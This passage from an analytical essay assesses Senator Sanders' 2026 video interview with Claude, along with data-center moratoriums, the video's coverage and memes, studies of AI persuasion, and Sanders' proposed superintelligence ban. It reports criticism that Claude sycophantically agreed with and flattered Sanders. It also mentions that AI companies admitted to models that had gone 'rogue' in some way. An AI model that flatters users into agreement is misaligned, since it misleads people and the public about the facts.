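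But the leverage might not last, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting its conditions. Companies would lobby for repeal if it looked cheaper than complying, and it probably would, because the conditions in Sanders' bill are so broad, especially the one about preventing job losses. A narrower bill that lifted the moratorium as soon as Congress passed specified privacy rules would give companies a much stronger reason to accept those rules.

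### Data that companies already have

Stopping construction also wouldn't delete anyone's data or prevent companies from collecting more. They could keep using their existing data centers, and tracking people's phones takes little computing power.

A defender can fairly answer that the halt is meant as a bargaining chip and doesn't have to protect privacy directly. But the argument then depends entirely on what lawmakers ask for, and Sanders' bill includes little on privacy. Fewer new data centers might also slow the spread of AI that reads people's messages or builds profiles from them. But companies would decide how to use the scarce computing power, and nothing in a moratorium would make them cut profiling first, which they might well keep because it makes money.

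### States and towns

The reply about local action has become much stronger since the video. According to Sanders' office, more than 100 communities already had moratoriums in March, and 12 states were considering them.

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own, according to Hughes (2026) in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Her executive order blocks new large data centers for up to a year to protect the environment and the power grid. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the stalled projects at $10 billion. By August, fourteen other states had considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data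 Centers*.

Then, in November, voters in 10 states voted against data centers in all but one of 41 local measures. Ohio had 21 of these measures. Piqua and four other communities there banned data centers outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban. Texas may go further. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

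These results seriously weaken the objection that industry money would block any moratorium. A super PAC can scare a senator by threatening to fund an opponent, but it can only advertise to the voters of Piqua, who may not be persuaded.

Local moratoriums give much less leverage over privacy, though. A company that can't build in one town can look for another, and a town council can't write national rules on personal data. People also support these measures mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise. New York could win concessions on the power grid in return for lifting its halt, but there's no particular reason to expect it to ask about consent.

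### A better second answer

Claude couldn't have known in March how the elections would go or what Congress would pass. It could still have agreed with Sanders that the industry's spending made federal rules less likely, and added that the same spending made a federal moratorium even less likely. It could have told him that states were already passing privacy laws and towns were halting construction. It could also have asked whether he wanted a moratorium for its own sake or as a way to get something else.

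Sanders has his own reasons for wanting a moratorium, including jobs, electricity prices and the fear of losing control of AI, and it does more to address some of those. But the conversation was about personal data, and Claude's first answer was a better way to protect that data than its second.

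## Did it work as political messaging?

Millions of people watched the video, and the press was split on it. No published study seems to have measured whether it changed viewers' minds. There is no good evidence that it changed policy, although opposition to data centers has grown a lot since March.

### A hearing that Sanders could call himself

Sanders is in the Senate minority, so he can't schedule a committee hearing or subpoena an executive without help from Republicans. But he could hold something that looked like a hearing whenever he liked, using a phone and a microphone stand.

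In some ways the video worked better than a real hearing. Executives come to hearings with legal advice, promise to follow up in writing, and can use up a senator's few minutes by answering a slightly different question. Claude answered the questions Sanders asked in short sentences that are easy to clip, and no other senator followed to defend the industry.

People can learn something when a witness evades a question. Kash Patel refused to promise the Senate that the FBI would stop buying location data, and the public learned something about the FBI from this because he runs it and could have made the promise. Claude had no secrets to keep from Sanders, so the public learned nothing comparable about Anthropic from its frank answers.

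Claude also made an old accusation newsworthy. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI, privacy* pointed out that Claude's facts about data harvesting were public before generative AI became popular, yet it put the line about money and profit under its headline. Sanders would have struggled to get the same attention by making the accusation himself.

The line also suited Sanders, who, Hayward noted, had recently moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs". Hayward thought they made good targets because they publicly mock progressive values and are close to President Trump.

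### Other politicians and their chatbots

In February 2023, the Australian MP Julian Hill read out part of a speech and then admitted that ChatGPT had written that part. According to the Taipei Times (2023), another passage by ChatGPT warned about job losses, discrimination and cyberattacks. As in the Sanders video, an AI company's product was listing the dangers of AI. But Hill also included some possible benefits that ChatGPT had supplied, such as cheaper and better healthcare. Hill was himself warning about the risks of AI, and he used the passages to show what the technology could already do, which his listeners could judge for themselves.

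The same year, the Japanese opposition lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani asked ChatGPT what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of parliament. Time reported that he used the replies to question Fumio Kishida about a Covid-19 bill, including whether Kishida had listened enough to local governments and health workers. ChatGPT suggested questions, as an aide would, for the prime minister to answer.

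A speech in the Parliament of South Australia (2025) came closer to Sanders' subject. The speaker told the lower house that anyone who searches Google for the risks of using generative AI for information will get an answer from Google's own Gemini. The answer includes a warning that chatbots make things up, for example by citing a study that doesn't exist. Gemini is a slightly odd source for this warning, but the claim is easy to check, because most people who use a chatbot for long will notice a mistake.

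Albania's government went further and gave an AI-generated character the title of minister. Fortune's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) covered the character's first appearance in parliament.

Since the Sanders video, the best-known case of a politician presenting a chatbot's words in public has been an accident. Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, was reading a speech about public confidence when he told his colleagues, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". The National (2026) said this was almost certainly a chatbot's message to whoever had asked for help with the speech. Angus King's use of Claude during a Senate hearing in April went much better, but he used it to look up figures rather than questioning it as a witness.

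No other politician seems to have copied Sanders' idea of interviewing a chatbot on camera about the AI industry. This is weak evidence about how well it worked, but campaigns had a whole election season to try it.

### Reach and coverage

Millions of people also watched Oliver's mistake, so a high view count doesn't show that a political video worked. Some of Sanders' viewers probably came to laugh at him too, and the count includes them along with the people he alarmed.

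Still, the attention was useful to Sanders, and the video cost much less than touring the country. The New Republic called the conversation with Claude his most noteworthy move of 2026 so far, recalling that a year earlier he had been giving speeches to crowds of thousands.

The video may have had a second round of viewers in the fall. In November, Sinclair shared a video with a different YouTube address, which is probably a re-upload or excerpt of the March conversation rather than a second interview. The question he quoted would fit the end of that conversation, and no news outlet seems to have reported another interview, though the attention the first one got makes coverage likely if there had been one. Public sources don't settle the question, but comparing the two videos would.

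Press reactions to the video depended a lot on the writer's usual subject. Left-leaning political writers mostly praised Sanders for taking up the issue. IBTimes UK opened its report with his argument that the industry's money had blocked regulation, which is about the best result a politician can expect from a news story.

Technology writers were much harsher. TechCrunch wrote that the conversation "misses the mark for anyone who understands how AI chatbots work" (the article appears in full as PoweredbyAI's *Bernie Sanders’ AI ‘gotcha’ video flops, but the memes are great*, 2026). Most voters don't understand chatbots very well, so a video could fail with people who do and still succeed with the public. But the criticism also reached people who know little about chatbots, many of whom will have seen only a headline saying that the video flopped.

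TechCrunch couldn't tell whether Sanders believed he had turned Claude into a whistleblower, or knew about AI sycophancy and didn't care because the video was just an ad. The answer affects how we judge his honesty, but not what viewers took from the video.

Some viewers drew lessons Sanders hadn't intended. Mike Masnick of Techdirt called the video one of the most "unintentionally revealing" demonstrations of AI's problems that any politician had produced, because it showed how readily a chatbot agrees with people. A student who wrote about it for Writing, Rhetoric, and AI concluded that politicians can use AI as a political tool, and suggested more research on AI and propaganda. Both lessons are useful to the public, but they encourage people to doubt what Claude said, while the video's caption had asked people to be shocked by it.

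### The memes

Many of the jokes were about Sanders frightening himself. The Daily Dot reproduced a meme based on the film *I, Robot*, in which a detective interrogates a robot. In the meme, Sanders tells Claude to "pretend to be a scary robot". The meme illustrates the critics' main argument, and far more people will look at a picture than read an article about sycophancy.

Other jokes targeted the AI companies. Will Manidis, the entrepreneur who compared Claude's answers to "Sanders" and "Trump", complained that companies had spent a trillion dollars on AI risk without anyone thinking to stop the model from telling Bernie Sanders "that you do crime". Another user wrote, perhaps as a compliment, that Sanders was consistently the only politician who takes AI companies' stated concerns about their technology at face value.

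The memes TechCrunch collected included one saying the senator should at least use Opus, Anthropic's more powerful model. Another read "i am once again asking you to stop the experiments", which seems to echo a video from his 2020 presidential campaign in which he was "once again" asking for financial support. Connelly, in *Twitter’s meme du jour takes inspiration from a Bernie Sanders campaign video*, found that the vast majority of the 2020 jokes were good-natured, and suggested Sanders might benefit in the end because so many people had donated.

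The 2026 memes were probably less useful to Sanders than the 2020 ones. In 2020, people put him into scenes about hungry cats and pop stars, which had nothing to do with whether his policies were good. The *I, Robot* meme only makes sense to someone who accepts that Claude was playing along. But it also spread the image of a senator questioning a phone to people who would not normally choose to watch nine minutes about privacy, and some of them may then have watched the video.

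### Does it help to have an AI say it?

The nearest experiments suggest that having Claude make the argument added little persuasive force, although none of them tested anything quite like the video.

In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They labeled it as the work of an expert AI model for some participants and of a human policy expert for others, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinion by about 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were.

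The experiment compared an AI with a neutral expert, so its result may not apply to Sanders, a famous politician whom many viewers already dislike. Those viewers might take a warning more seriously from somebody else. If the result does apply, Sanders could have read Claude's sentences aloud himself and persuaded about as many people.

Zakary Tormala and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more open to a message they disagreed with when they believed an AI had produced it, apparently because they thought an AI was better informed and less intent on persuading them. This suggests that a conservative who ignores Sanders might listen to Claude. But the video loses much of this advantage by making the attempt to persuade obvious. Claude speaks under Sanders' caption, over ominous music, and ends up agreeing with him.

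People don't necessarily see chatbots as neutral on politics, either. In another 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as leaning left. So a Republican who watches Claude tell Sanders he is absolutely right may conclude that Claude is biased. The study didn't ask people to compare chatbots with politicians, whom they might well have rated worse.

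In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied a more worrying effect they call "cognitive surrender," in which people adopt an AI's answer without examining it. They gave 1,372 people about seven puzzles each, for a total of 9,593 trials. They used puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

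Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half the trials. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing helped, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate.

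Those numbers don't apply to the video. Shaw and Nave's participants had a puzzle to solve, chose to ask for help, and could save effort by copying the answer. Someone watching Sanders hasn't asked anything and doesn't have to give an answer, so they have less reason to let Claude think for them. But they also have less chance of catching a mistake, because checking what data brokers sell takes much longer than the minute needed to work out the price of a ball.

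Flattery may be easier for viewers to see than for the person being flattered. The psychologist Roos Vonk found in 2002 that people who receive a compliment tend to think better of the flatterer than onlookers do. Her flatterers were human, but the same probably applies to "You're absolutely right, Senator," which struck many viewers as comical. But viewers can't learn which facts Claude left out just by noticing the compliment.

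A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group the video, another a version in which Sanders makes the same points alone, and a third something unrelated, then ask everyone that day and again a month later what they think about data collection. Roughly 600 people per group would probably be enough to detect a difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers should report results for Republicans separately, because persuading only Sanders' supporters would be a much smaller achievement.

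Ordinary opinion polls can't replace such a test, but they do show that Sanders had a receptive audience. According to Hayward, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI in an NBC poll in March. Sanders cited a Quinnipiac poll to The New Republic in which 55% of Americans, including most Republicans, thought AI would do more harm than good in their lives. But Ryan O'Donnell, who runs the polling firm Data for Progress, told the magazine that Sanders was speaking to anxiety voters "are already feeling". If so, the video may have given people words for a worry they already had, an effect that would be very hard to see in a national poll.

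### Did it move policy?

The movement to pause datacenter construction was already growing before the video. Sanders announced his moratorium bill six days after the video, but he had supported the idea since December, when more than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a moratorium. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's office, also describes temporary bans that towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina passed from August 2025 onward.

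According to The New Republic, the clearest sign of Sanders' influence was that two Democratic governors who might run for president, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had become less enthusiastic about data centers. Sanders' adviser Faiz Shakir said they had "underestimated the public anger". Sanders may have helped to organize that anger through speeches, op-eds and videos, but much of it is about electricity bills, water and noise, whereas he had asked Claude about privacy.

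Sanders didn't credit the video either when he discussed support for the moratorium in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. He said it had little support at first, then pointed to two state legislatures and hundreds of communities that had since taken it up, without mentioning Claude.

### From privacy to superintelligence

Sanders gave that interview to promote a much more ambitious idea, an AI sovereign wealth fund, which the public would own. The top AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into the fund. His office calculated that it could send every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that is $340 billion a year, so a fund that paid out 5% of its value annually would need to hold nearly $7 trillion. Sanders said the checks mattered less than giving the public half the representation at every major AI company and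 the power to block harmful projects.

The proposal treats people's data as a contribution that companies should pay for, whereas in the March video Sanders had treated its use as a violation of privacy. He told NPR that the public deserves a share of the profits because AI is built on human knowledge, including every book, every poem and the interview he was giving. The two positions are compatible, but a $1,000 check wouldn't stop data brokers from selling people's locations.

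Sanders had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who met him for about an hour and "was not enthusiastic". Sanders also doubted that Trump would support it, even though Trump had talked about starting a sovereign wealth fund of his own.

By August, Sanders was mainly worried about humans losing control of AI. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each admitted that their models had gone rogue in some way. Sanders told their chief executives to pause development in a letter that quoted the companies' old promises. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* quoted the letter's final warning that if they didn't act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

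On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. They released the bill itself on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the penalties could include forced dissolution for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

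The ban is also broader than Sanders made it sound. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In his post announcing the ban, Sanders described it as a mind "smarter than any human" that operates beyond our control. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so the ban could arguably cover a product that was already on sale.

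### Conservative allies and the Senate

The campaign has given Sanders an unusual ally in Steve Bannon, one of Trump's earliest advisers. Both were due to speak on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*. Axios noted that the two men already both opposed data centers. Before his speech, Sanders said the danger from AI was "probably greater" than that from nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater"*.

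The video probably contributed little to this alliance. Conservatives gave it some of its most scornful reviews, and they have their own reasons for opposing AI companies. In December, Curtis was still mocking Sanders for being alarmed about AI while the United States is competing with China.

His Senate colleagues have mostly preferred narrower measures. In April, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, and Brian Schatz, the Democrat who had told reporters he was wary of chatbots, led a bill that would make AI companies offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described it as an early test of whether Congress can write such rules without violating the First Amendment. Neither that bill nor the permitting law Trump signed in December, which deals with electricity, restricts the data collection that Claude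 described to Sanders.

Two days after Sanders promised the AI companies that he and his colleagues would act, Salon ran a commentary saying the Senate was ignoring him. When he announced the ban in September, Axios reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Like the moratorium bill, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

Common Dreams reported that the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a milder bill in the House on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The bill would direct a federal agency to publish safety guidelines for AI agents, but companies would not have to follow them.

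Sanders has talked about the need for a wake-up call throughout the year, but his view of where it comes from has changed. In March, Claude's answers were supposed to wake people up. In August, his letter quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had described the rogue models as a wake-up call. By mid-September, Sanders thought Congress had received its wake-up call (Fadel, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*).

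By then, Sanders could also point to statements by the leaders of AI companies. In the week he announced the ban, Altman said of OpenAI that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders acknowledged they were losing control of their technology, society shouldn't let them make it more advanced. Because Altman runs OpenAI, his statement was much closer to the confession that many viewers thought they had heard from Claude.
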